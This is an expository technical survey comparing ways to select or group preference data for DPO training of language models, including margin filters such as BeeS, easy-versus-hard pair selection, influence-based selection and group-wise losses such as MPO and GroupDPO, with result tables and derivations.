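Two sources that agree thus give more confidence than either does alone. Disagreement lowers the combined score sharply. With the same limits, a margin of zero becomes 0.2, whereas a true probability would be 0.5. Combining that 0.2 with a 0.8 from the other source gives only 0.5. A margin of −2 or lower becomes 0, which excludes the pair on its own.

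The formula assumes that the two sources make independent errors. The weak correlation between external and implicit margins is some evidence for this, although both sources could still share a bias, such as a bias toward long answers.

### Results with 2,000 and 6,000 pairs

The first experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH (Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness) and UltraFeedback. These are the win rates, in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

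| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| 2,000 with the widest external margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| 2,000 with the widest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| 2,000 with implicit margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| 2,000 with the most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| 2,000 chosen by BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
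| The full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

BeeS beat the full dataset by 46.5 points on TL;DR using about 2% of the pairs, and by almost 11 points on UltraFeedback using about 3%. On HH the full dataset won by 1.75 points, but with 400 test prompts that gap could be due to chance. BeeS was the only selection rule in the table that did well on all three datasets. Each kind of margin, used alone, did worse than random selection on one of the three.

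Comparing BeeS with the full dataset exaggerates the benefit of selection, because 2,000 random pairs also beat the full dataset on TL;DR and UltraFeedback. Those full-data runs evidently went wrong, perhaps because two passes over that many noisy labels were too much for a 3B model. BeeS beat random pairs by 37 points on TL;DR, 6 on HH and 9 on UltraFeedback.

The row for negative margins covers pairs where the small model clearly favours the response labelled as worse. Training on these pairs did far more damage than training on near-ties. The training loss still fell as quickly as it did on the clearest pairs, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

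For the second experiment, Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the dataset, and trained two versions of Llama-3-8B. The Base version had been through SFT only, while Instruct is Meta's finished chat model. One of the two datasets was UltraFeedback. The other, Llama-UltraFeedback, has the same prompts but takes its pairs from the Instruct model's own responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers:

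| Dataset and model | 6,000 random | 6,000 from BeeS | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Base | 12.33 | 19.53 | 17.32 |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 22.74 | 30.03 | 28.64 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | 11.58 | 21.67 | 19.92 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct | 31.51 | 36.36 | 32.31 |

Here the random pairs did worse than the full dataset every time, so BeeS's lead came from how it selected pairs. Deng and colleagues report a lead of around 4% over the full dataset, which is correct for the raw win rates. After correcting for length, the lead ranges from 1.4 to 4.1 points. It also varied widely between models, from 8 points for Mistral-7B and 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B to only 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model they tried.

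With a lower $\beta$ (a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model), fewer selected pairs were needed. At 0.01 instead of 0.1, 3,000 pairs matched the full dataset. But the lower setting could also damage the model's output. After two passes over 6,000 wide-margin pairs, the Llama and Mistral models sometimes produced repetitive or chaotic text, and their win rates dropped by more than ten points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the better responses fell from −400 to −1,400, while that of the worse ones fell from −600 to −4,600. The DPO loss permits this because it rewards a wider margin even when both responses become less probable. A lower learning rate or a single pass over the data prevented the collapse.

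### Filtering pairs that the model has just written

The iterative experiment is the hardest test for the view that every generated response is worth using. In each of three rounds, BeeS keeps 5,000 of 20,000 newly generated pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct finished with a length-controlled win rate of 48.49% and a raw win rate of 54.99%, compared with 44.51% and 53.12% without the filter. The Base model finished with a length-controlled win rate of 32.31%, compared with 29.03% without the filter, although the filtered run had been slightly behind after the first round.

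The paper's introduction swaps the two headline figures, giving 54.99% as the length-controlled rate rather than the raw rate. The results table is almost certainly right, because this model's raw rate is higher than its length-controlled rate in every round, with or without the filter. This is normal for a model that writes long answers.

Filtering at this stage saves only training time. In each round, generating the responses still took about an hour and a half, and scoring them took about two hours.

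All of these results depend on GPT-4 as the judge, and none of the tests has known correct answers. A filter that keeps the pairs on which a reward model is most confident could partly be training the language model to produce responses that AI judges rate highly. Deng and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and reported no error bars, saying that such experiments are expensive and "relatively robust". Without error bars, readers can't tell whether a lead of 1.4 points is due to chance, though the 37-point lead on TL;DR is probably too large to be.

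### Dropping the pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also discard unclear pairs, but they blame the model's limits more than the labels. They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which a model reliably favoured the better response. Four models learned the pairs in much the same order across 40 runs with different training data.

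Tracking every pair through training takes a lot of computation, so Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, estimates each pair's difficulty from held-out loss instead. It splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model with DPO on each half, and measures each model's loss on the other half. It does this three times, averages the three losses for each pair, and keeps the pairs with the lowest averages. For UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest 50%. Training the six extra models takes about as much computation as three runs on the full dataset, so the method uses less data in the final run but more computation overall.

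On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. Raw win rates rose more, partly because the method favours longer responses. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as ordering them from easiest to hardest, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. This test would detect labels that are mostly wrong, but it would miss near-ties with close to arbitrary labels, because about half of those labels would be wrong before the reversal and about half after it.

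Their evidence on model size is better. With Qwen-2.5 models, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. This would also explain why BeeS gave the 14B model only a tiny gain, since a tenth of the data may leave out many pairs that a model that size could have learned from.

### The argument for hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same loss function in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. DPO makes only small updates for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so they conclude that the model learns most from pairs with small margins. They add that these pairs carry the most information, because a model is most uncertain when it gives each response a 50% chance of winning. They compute implicit margins with a model already trained on preferences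 and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

In tests on four datasets, covering both reward model training and DPO, the selection method outperformed five others. It also beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases, and it worked best when it kept between 10% and 15% of the data.

Qi and colleagues' argument is less convincing than their results. A large update helps only if the label is right. The size of the update also depends on the margin under the model being trained, but Qi and colleagues compute margins with a different model. Their derivation assumes that margins are never negative, yet their method picks the pairs with the most negative margins first. Pairs of that kind did the most damage in experiments by Deng and colleagues. The two teams' results may conflict because they used different scoring models and mostly different datasets, but neither set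 of experiments shows whether that is the reason.

Deng and colleagues' own results include some evidence in favour of hard pairs. One of their baselines selected 6,000 pairs in which the two responses were very similar. On the Base model, these pairs were little better than random ones. On the Instruct model, they were 3 to 5 points better than random pairs, and with the model's own responses they beat the full dataset, 34.95% to 32.31%. A model with more training seems to benefit more from close comparisons.

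Part of the dispute comes from calling a pair "hard" both when its responses are almost equally good and when the model has not yet learned a difference that is obvious to a good judge. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) separates the two by subtracting the model's current implicit margin from the external margin. The highest-scoring pairs have a clear winner that the model does not yet strongly prefer. If two pairs both have an external margin of 3 and the model's own margins are 0.5 and 2.8, the first pair scores 2.5 and the second 0.2.

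BeeS would rank the second pair higher because it favors a wide implicit margin. It computes that margin with a separate small model as a second check on the label, whereas the subtraction uses the margin from the model in training to measure what that model still has to learn.

### Clear comparisons and good answers

Wide-margin pairs may work largely because their better responses tend to be very good, and less because of the margin itself. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the better response is the main influence on DPO's results and that the quality of the worse one matters much less.

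In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared margin and quality as criteria for selecting preference data. They separated out the third of UltraFeedback prompts whose responses varied most in score, then split the rest into prompts with high and low average scores. With DPO on Llama-3-8B, the third with high average scores and low variation reached 17.73% on AlpacaEval, close to the 18.19% from the full dataset. A random third reached 13.47%, and the third with the most variation reached 8.59%. The result did not hold for Mistral-7B, where all the subsets scored within 0.6 points of each other on the same test.

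The Llama figures are evidence against selecting by margin alone. They conflict with the results of Deng and colleagues, who found that pairs with the widest external margins beat random pairs on a similar model and the same dataset, possibly because Lee and colleagues measured variation across all four responses to a prompt, which may differ from the margin between the two responses in a pair. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, also found a problem with choosing the widest margins. Small-margin pairs did poorly in their work, but pairing the best of many samples with the worst was not the best choice either.

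If the quality of the better response matters so much, discarding close pairs wastes good answers. Pang and colleagues address this objection to both BeeS and Selective DPO. They first confirmed that DPO results get worse as pairs get closer, by training on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels of difficulty. They then ran DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.5, followed by SFT on the better responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. This beat DPO alone on three AI-judged benchmarks.

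SFT trains only on the response labeled better, so a wrong label on a close pair matters little, because the two answers are almost equally good and a model can safely imitate either. The experiment supports the claim that close pairs make poor comparisons, but it also shows that deleting them loses some useful training text.

### Two attempts to explain the contradiction

Two papers from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, try to explain why some researchers favour easy pairs and others hard ones. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues suspected that other factors had distorted earlier comparisons. They defined difficulty using an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They then compared easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO, and for a form of reinforcement learning that compares several rollouts for one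 prompt. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller models, and training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

The advantage of easy pairs persisted with noise added to the reward estimates, but it did not depend on noise. This is a problem for any explanation based only on bad labels, including the shrinkage theory. Easy pairs seem to help for another reason as well, plausibly the limits of small models.

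The other paper concludes that no single ranking of pairs suits every model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, wanted to know how much each pair helps a model on validation data, meaning pairs held back from training. The direct way is to train the model once with the pair and once without it, which would take thousands of runs. An influence function estimates the answer from gradients, the directions in which training would move the model's parameters:

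$$\text{IF}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d)$$

The first term is the gradient on the validation data and the second is the gradient on the pair $d$. The product is large when learning from the pair would also improve the model on the validation data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The low-influence pairs made the models worse at ranking new pairs. The high-influence pairs helped at first, but then the loss on test pairs rose while the average margin kept growing, a sign that the models were becoming overconfident about some pairs and getting worse on the rest. Only the middle third improved the models steadily. The researchers attribute this to the validation labels, which are themselves subjective, so a pair that matches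 them too closely is suspect.

Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a model with a billion parameters. A faster substitute takes five minutes. It measures each pair's implicit margin and how much the pair's loss drops after the model trains on validation data, then keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range on both. Trained on the 64% of UltraFeedback selected this way, Llama-3.1-8B won 83.97% of comparisons with its starting version on UltraFeedback's test prompts. It won 77.61% when trained on all the data and 82.68% when an external reward model chose the pairs. Training on only the discarded pairs still gave 64.25%, so for this model most of them were weak rather than harmful.

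The pairs selected for different models overlapped less when the models came from different families, which supports the claim that a pair's value depends on the model. That dependence would also explain why a subset that helped in one laboratory failed in another. But selecting pairs for each model was only slightly better in these experiments than selecting them with an external reward model, and on one test with Qwen3-8B the reward model's choices did as well or better. Ranking pairs without considering the model being trained therefore gives much of the benefit.

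Wibisono and colleagues would keep the easiest pairs, as would Gao and colleagues, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues discard the pairs with the widest implicit margins. Some of this disagreement may come from when they take their measurements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measure the margin after the model has trained once on the same pairs, so a wide margin may just mean that the model has memorised the pair. Gao and colleagues measure difficulty with models that have never seen the pair, so a low loss means that the preference can be learned from other pairs.

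## The case for training on every response to a prompt

By the time BeeS and competing filters select from finished pairs, the dataset builder has usually thrown away most of the responses. Advocates of training on every response object to discarding them, because a discarded response takes as much work to generate and score as one that is kept. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, argue that discarding responses wastes both computation and useful feedback.

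Training on every response also includes those of middling quality, which are the kind the model will most often write for users. A method that always pairs the best response with the worst shows the model a large difference in quality but never trains on these typical responses.

### From rankings to sets

The idea is slightly older than DPO. A method called RRHF (2023) trained a model on several ranked responses to each prompt. Later methods, including PRO and LiPO, used full rankings, which Leng and colleagues describe as an extension of pairwise comparison through the Plackett-Luce model. This model gives each response a strength $w = e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, and treats a ranking as a series of choices:

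$$P(y_1 \text{ first}, y_2 \text{ second}, \dots) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_{i+1} + \dots + w_n}$$

If three responses have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the first ranks top with probability 4/7 and the second ranks next, of the remaining two, with probability 2/3, so this order has a probability of about 0.38. With two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

A full ranking needs very good labels. If the second and third responses are about equally good, the ranking still puts one above the other, and the model learns that order as if the difference were real. Training on more responses also doesn't guarantee a better model. In results that Gupta and colleagues reprint from an earlier paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 31.3% with RRHF and 40.3% with DPO.

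Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, introduced Self-Contrast, a method that doesn't require anyone to rank or score responses. It takes one good response from an SFT dataset and has the model write 32 or 64 more. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that their meanings can be compared, removes the responses most similar to the good one. DPO then pairs the good response with up to 16 of the rest.

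The reasoning is that good answers to a question tend to resemble each other, while bad ones go wrong in many ways. Extra bad answers should therefore add more information than extra good ones. Liu and colleagues express this with a number $\lambda$, which is roughly the share of the variation between training pairs that comes from the bad responses. One good response with $m$ bad ones then estimates the ideal training direction as accurately as $l$ ordinary pairs when

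$$m \ge \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 1/l - 1}$$

The benefit of adding bad responses diminishes quickly. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, three bad responses help as much as two pairs and nine help as much as three pairs, but no number of them can help as much as four pairs. The theorem also assumes that all pairs are drawn from the same distribution, so it doesn't account for the variety that new prompts would add.

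The experiments, which used Mistral-7B, also showed diminishing returns on two general datasets. Training on eight bad responses per prompt beat training on one on MT-Bench, where a model grades answers out of 10, but going from eight to 16 changed the score by no more than 0.02. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, the win rate kept rising, from 82.3% with one bad response to 83.7% with eight and 85.5% with 16. Using eight bad responses instead of one also meant training on eight times as many pairs, so some of the gain could have come from longer training.

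Gupta and colleagues' method, MPO, compares a set of good responses with a set of bad ones, without ranking the responses inside either set. They prove a bound on what they call alignment bias, the gap between the qualities a model learns from a limited sample of good responses and the qualities of acceptable responses in general. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound is proportional to one over the square root of the number of good responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it. The proof assumes independent samples. In practice a reward model picks the good responses, and if it consistently favors long answers, adding more of its picks will not remove that bias.

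### Three losses for a response group

Let $u_i$ be the implicit reward of response $i$, as in DPO, and let $P$ and $N$ be the sets of good and bad responses to one prompt. The All-Pairs loss averages the DPO loss over every good-bad pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{All-Pairs}} = \frac{1}{|P||N|} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in N} -\log \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

MPO turns all the implicit rewards into strengths and raises the good set's share of the total:

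$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in P} e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k \in P \cup N} e^{u_k}}$$

The Softmax loss compares each good response with all the bad ones combined:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Softmax}} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} -\log \sigma\Big(u_i - \log \sum_{j \in N} e^{u_j}\Big)$$

All three are identical to the DPO loss when each set has only one response.

Suppose a prompt has two good responses with implicit rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, and two bad ones with 0.5 and −1.0. The model ranks three of the four good-bad pairs correctly, but it prefers the first bad response to the second good one. The pair losses are:

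| | Bad response at 0.5 | Bad response at −1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Good response at 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Good response at 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.26 |

The All-Pairs loss is the mean of the pair losses, 0.43, and half of it comes from the misordered pair. If the dataset had kept only the widest pair, 1.0 against −1.0, the loss would have been 0.13. The model would seem to have little left to learn from this prompt, and training would never correct the misordered pair.

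The losses also differ in which responses they change most. The next table gives the size of the push on each implicit reward, with a plus sign for a push upwards:

| Loss | Good, 1.0 | Good, 0.2 | Bad, 0.5 | Bad, −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the widest pair | +0.12 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| All-Pairs | +0.12 | +0.20 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| MPO | +0.23 | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.06 |
| Softmax | +0.21 | +0.31 | −0.43 | −0.10 |

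All three group losses most strongly lower the probability of the bad response to which the model assigns too much probability. Among the good responses, All-Pairs and Softmax mostly raise the one to which the model assigns too little, while MPO mostly raises the one that is already more probable, because a single very probable good response is enough to give the good set a large share of the total probability.

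### Why averaging over all pairs reduces noise

Leng and colleagues give a short proof that All-Pairs is a less noisy version of DPO on random pairs. For one prompt, let $\ell_{ij}$ be the DPO loss on good response $i$ and bad response $j$. Random-pair DPO draws one response from each set and follows the gradient of that pair's loss, $g_{\text{pair}}$. All-Pairs follows the average gradient over all the pairs:

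$$g_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{|P||N|} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in N} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{ij}$$

Every pair is equally likely to come up in the random draw, so for a given group the expected value of $g_{\text{pair}}$ is exactly $g_{\text{AP}}$. Across all prompts, the two methods therefore have the same expected gradient, $\mu$. To compare their noise, split the random pair's error in two:

$$g_{\text{pair}} - \mu = (g_{\text{pair}} - g_{\text{AP}}) + (g_{\text{AP}} - \mu)$$

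Squaring both sides and averaging produces two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because within any one group the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}} - \mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{AP}} - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}} - g_{\text{AP}}\|^2$$

The last term is the noise from picking an arbitrary pair. It can't be negative, so All-Pairs never has more variance than random-pair DPO. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao-Blackwellisation. The gradients in Leng and colleagues' training runs were smaller and steadier with All-Pairs.

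The proof applies only to random pairs. Choosing the best and worst responses involves no random draw and gives a different expected gradient, so the proof doesn't show which of the two methods trains a better model.

The proof also leaves out compute. Training on a group of 16 puts eight times as many responses through the model as training on a single pair. With the same compute, random-pair DPO could average over eight times as many prompts, which would cut both the variance between prompts, $V_b$, and the variance from the choice of pair, $V_w$, to an eighth. Random pairs then have less noise whenever $(V_b + V_w)/8 < V_b$, or $V_w < 7V_b$. So the proof is a weak argument for training on groups when scored responses to many more prompts are available. It is a much stronger argument when they aren't, because each new prompt would need new responses.

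### What GroupDPO found

Leng and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of these losses in April 2026. They took prompts from a public preference dataset, collected responses from 16 different models, and formed the good and bad sets from the top and bottom of a reward model's ranking. The groups had 16 responses for the 4B and 7B models and eight for the 32B model.

These are the average scores over 15 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following (13 for Gemma, which was too weak for two of the mathematics tests):

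| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after SFT | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on the good set | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random good-bad pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best and worst response | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-Pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

On the two Olmo models, All-Pairs beat random-pair DPO by 3.5 and 3.1 points. This is better evidence than most of the filtered-pair experiments provide, because these benchmarks have answers or rules that a program can check. On the 4B model, Softmax tied with random-pair DPO, and the other group losses did slightly worse.

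The gain was also uneven across subjects. For the 32B model, All-Pairs raised the mathematics average from 52.8 to 59.6 but the average of the other tests only from 59.0 to 59.5. Leng and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report partly by its mathematics scores, which also count towards the averages. They did this for every method, so it should not favour any of them by much.

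Training on more responses per prompt helped, but most of the benefit came from the first eight. With All-Pairs, the 7B model's average score rose from 48.5 with two responses per prompt to 50.6 with four, 51.7 with eight and 52.0 with 16. With Softmax, it peaked at 51.8 with eight and fell to 50.9 with 16.

Except for rejection fine-tuning, every training method in the table combined a preference loss with the SFT loss on the good responses. Without the SFT term, group-wise training of the 7B model collapsed. All-Pairs, MPO and Softmax each reached an average of at least 42 within 300 steps but fell to 11.3, 4.5 and 8.8 by the end of training. Random-pair DPO without the term still finished at 45.6. Leng and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of the good responses dropped sharply under every group loss, meaning that those responses became less probable, as can happen with DPO.

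This term also complicates the comparison with DPO. All-Pairs trains the model to imitate eight good responses per prompt, while DPO trains it to imitate one. Rejection fine-tuning on the same good responses reached only 42.7 on the 7B model, so imitation can't explain the whole result, but it may explain part of the lead over DPO.

Every method ran for the same 1,139 steps over the same prompts, so the group methods processed far more responses. Leng and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal computation. Their results support the claim that a developer who already has the responses can get a better model from them, but don't establish that group-wise training is the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

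The groups may also have left out the middle of the ranking. Leng and colleagues do not state how many responses they collected for each prompt before taking the top and bottom ones. If each of the 16 models wrote one, a group of 16 would include them all, but a group of eight would omit half. Leng and colleagues also discarded prompts where the scores of the good and bad sets overlapped, which mildly favored prompts with clear margins. Gupta and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt in their on-policy runs and dropped the middle one.

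A second GroupDPO experiment came closer to training on every response. Qwen3-4B generated eight answers to each mathematics problem during training, and a program sorted them into correct and incorrect. The split could be in any proportion, and no answer had to be dropped for a middling score. Averages over six mathematics benchmarks were 45.7 for random-pair DPO, 46.6 for All-Pairs, 47.3 for Softmax and 47.6 for MPO. These gains are smaller than those on the Olmo models, but they come from a 4B model, so size alone probably doesn't explain why Gemma didn't benefit.

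### Fitting a large group into memory

Group losses were hard to use because they needed so much memory. The gradient for each response depends on the scores of the others, so the obvious implementation runs the whole group through the model and stores the intermediate values for every response until it can compute the gradients. In Leng and colleagues' main experiments, this would have required more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on each processor.

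Their solution uses two passes. The first computes every $u_i$ without storing what a gradient calculation would need. From these scores a program works out $c_i$, the derivative of the group loss with respect to each $u_i$. Apart from their signs, the pushes in the table for the four-response example are these derivatives. The second pass treats them as constants and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sur}} = \sum_i c_i \, u_i(\theta)$$

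By the chain rule, this sum has the same gradient as the original loss at the current parameters. Each response contributes a separate term, so the program can process one response at a time and clear the memory before the next. It recalculates the $c_i$ at every step.

Another way to save memory is to write out all the pairs and train on them one by one. A group of 16 responses has 64 good-bad pairs, so this method processes 128 responses, with each of the 16 appearing in eight pairs. The two-pass method processes each response only twice, and the first pass takes less compute than the second.

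### More responses or more prompts

Gupta and colleagues compared MPO with DPO under equal budgets, though only on Mistral-7B. With equal training time, MPO had the higher AlpacaEval 2 score at every checkpoint. MPO trained on 25% of the prompts also beat DPO trained on 50%. Both runs used the same number of responses, since MPO used four per prompt and DPO used two, so adding responses to each prompt helped more than adding prompts.

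Their main on-policy result is less reliable because they copied the DPO figure from an earlier paper instead of running DPO on their own scored responses. In that comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.0% with MPO and 40.3% with DPO. When they trained models with both methods themselves on UltraFeedback's existing responses, MPO led by only 1.5 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 on Mistral-7B. They also report that the Llama model improved steadily as the number of responses rose from two to eight.

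*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) studied the same trade-off at a larger scale, with a fixed budget of 10 million generated responses per round. A reward model scored the trained model's answers out of 10. Sampling 100 responses to each of 100,000 prompts gave a score of 7.80, 200 responses to each of 50,000 gave 7.89, and 400 responses to each of 25,000 gave 7.88. Halving the number of prompts and doubling the responses to each therefore barely changed the score. But ALMA trained only on the best response to each prompt and discarded the rest, so extra responses can be worth generating even if the model never trains on them.

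A small curated set of prompts can also be combined with a large group of responses to each prompt. *DGPO* (2026) starts from the 817 mathematics problems in LIMO. One model writes a reversed version of each problem, such as finding a total from an average, and another writes three solutions to each version. The solutions to the question asked form the good set, and the solutions to its reverse form the bad set. Group-wise training on this data raised average accuracy by up to 3.6%. The bad responses are correct solutions to a different question, so the result may not carry over to a model's ordinary mistakes.

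### How much of the signal is in one good pair

The main objection to group-wise training is that a model may get most of the benefit from a well-chosen pair. Leng and colleagues' table supports this. Replacing random pairs with the best and worst responses gave more than half of the All-Pairs gain on both Olmo models, using an eighth of the responses on the 7B model and a quarter on the 32B. On the 32B model it also matched Softmax. All-Pairs still led by 1.5 and 1.2 points, but without error bars it is hard to know how much of that is chance.

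This recipe remains in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt, having a large model score them, and running DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The developers excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to prefer a particular length.

Pairing the best response with the worst stops working well when there are many samples to choose from. Xiao and colleagues sampled between five and 200 responses per prompt and trained four models on the best and worst. Adding samples mostly didn't help, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got steadily worse. To find better pairs, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven points in the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) on either side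 of the mean. They then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings.

The best results usually came from pairing a response near $\mu + 2\sigma$ with one near $\mu - 2\sigma$. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points above the usual method. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave 34.63%, which fits the evidence that narrow margins make poor comparisons. Pairs that included the worst response had the lowest training loss but not the best results, perhaps because the worst of 200 responses is so bad that the model can reject it without learning much about quality.

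Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend using the best of all the samples as the good response and the worst of five random samples as the bad one. They treat the worst of five as an approximation of $\mu - 2\sigma$, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean. The exact position therefore probably matters less than avoiding the extreme. With this rule, performance improved as the number of samples grew, up to a point.

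ALMA offers similar evidence. When Yasunaga and colleagues tried DPO, pairing the best response with a random one worked better than pairing it with the worst or ordering two random responses, though they give no figures for this comparison. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, which is well into the range where Xiao and colleagues found the worst response to be a poor choice.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, report the most awkward result for All-Pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt, using each response's average token probability as its implicit reward. They varied only how the loss combined the responses:

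| Comparisons for each prompt | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best against one random other | 5.96 | 19.1 |
| Best against each of the other three, as separate losses | 5.84 | 5.1 |
| Best against the other three, merged into one loss | 6.16 | 21.6 |
| All six pairs, as separate losses | 5.72 | 14.6 |
| All six pairs, merged into one loss | 5.77 | 7.8 |
| Full ranking | 5.87 | 5.4 |

Only one of the five ways of using all four responses beat training on a single pair. Training on all six pairs was worse on both tests, whether or not the loss merged them.

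This conflicts with GroupDPO less than it seems to. GroupDPO never compares two good responses or two bad ones, whereas the full set of six pairs includes neighbours in the ranking, whose order may be close to arbitrary. Xie and colleagues also used neither a reference model nor an SFT term, and Leng and colleagues' group-wise runs collapsed without an SFT term. The methods in the second and third rows make the same three comparisons but score 5.1 and 21.6 on Arena-Hard, which suggests that the form of the loss can matter more than the number of responses.

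Gupta and colleagues' follow-up also partly supports the objection. A weighted version of MPO keeps the middle responses in the group but gives more influence to responses whose scores are far from the prompt's average. This weighting raised the on-policy win rate from 49.0% to 52.1% on Llama and from 28.2% to 29.5% on Mistral.

### When on-policy responses help

The argument about wasted responses assumes that a model's own responses are worth training on. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested this with two rounds of DPO. In each round, the training pairs came either from UltraFeedback's fixed responses or from the model itself. The same reward model labelled both kinds. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

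| Source of responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, on-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama, already a finished chat model, always gained more from its own responses. Phi-2, the smallest and weakest of the three, did better with fixed responses. Zephyr, which started from a model with only SFT, reached 33.3% after a first round on fixed responses and a second on its own, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own.

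Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. A model that rarely writes good answers first needs varied examples of what people prefer, and its own samples contain too few of these. Once it can write good answers, it gains more from comparing high-quality responses. To separate the effect of quality from that of on-policy sampling, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than those in the fixed dataset but less varied. In a first round of training, the Llama responses raised the win rate by only 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did. In a second round, after one on fixed data, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more fixed data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Quality therefore seems to account for much of the on-policy advantage in the second stage, but not all of it.

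They also propose a test for choosing between the two sources. For each prompt, a reward model compares two of the model's own responses with two from the fixed dataset. If the fixed responses win more often, the developer should train on those first. The test was right for Llama and Phi-2 in both rounds, and for Zephyr before training and after a round of training on fixed data. It was wrong for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when it indicated using the model's own responses again but the fixed responses produced the larger gain.

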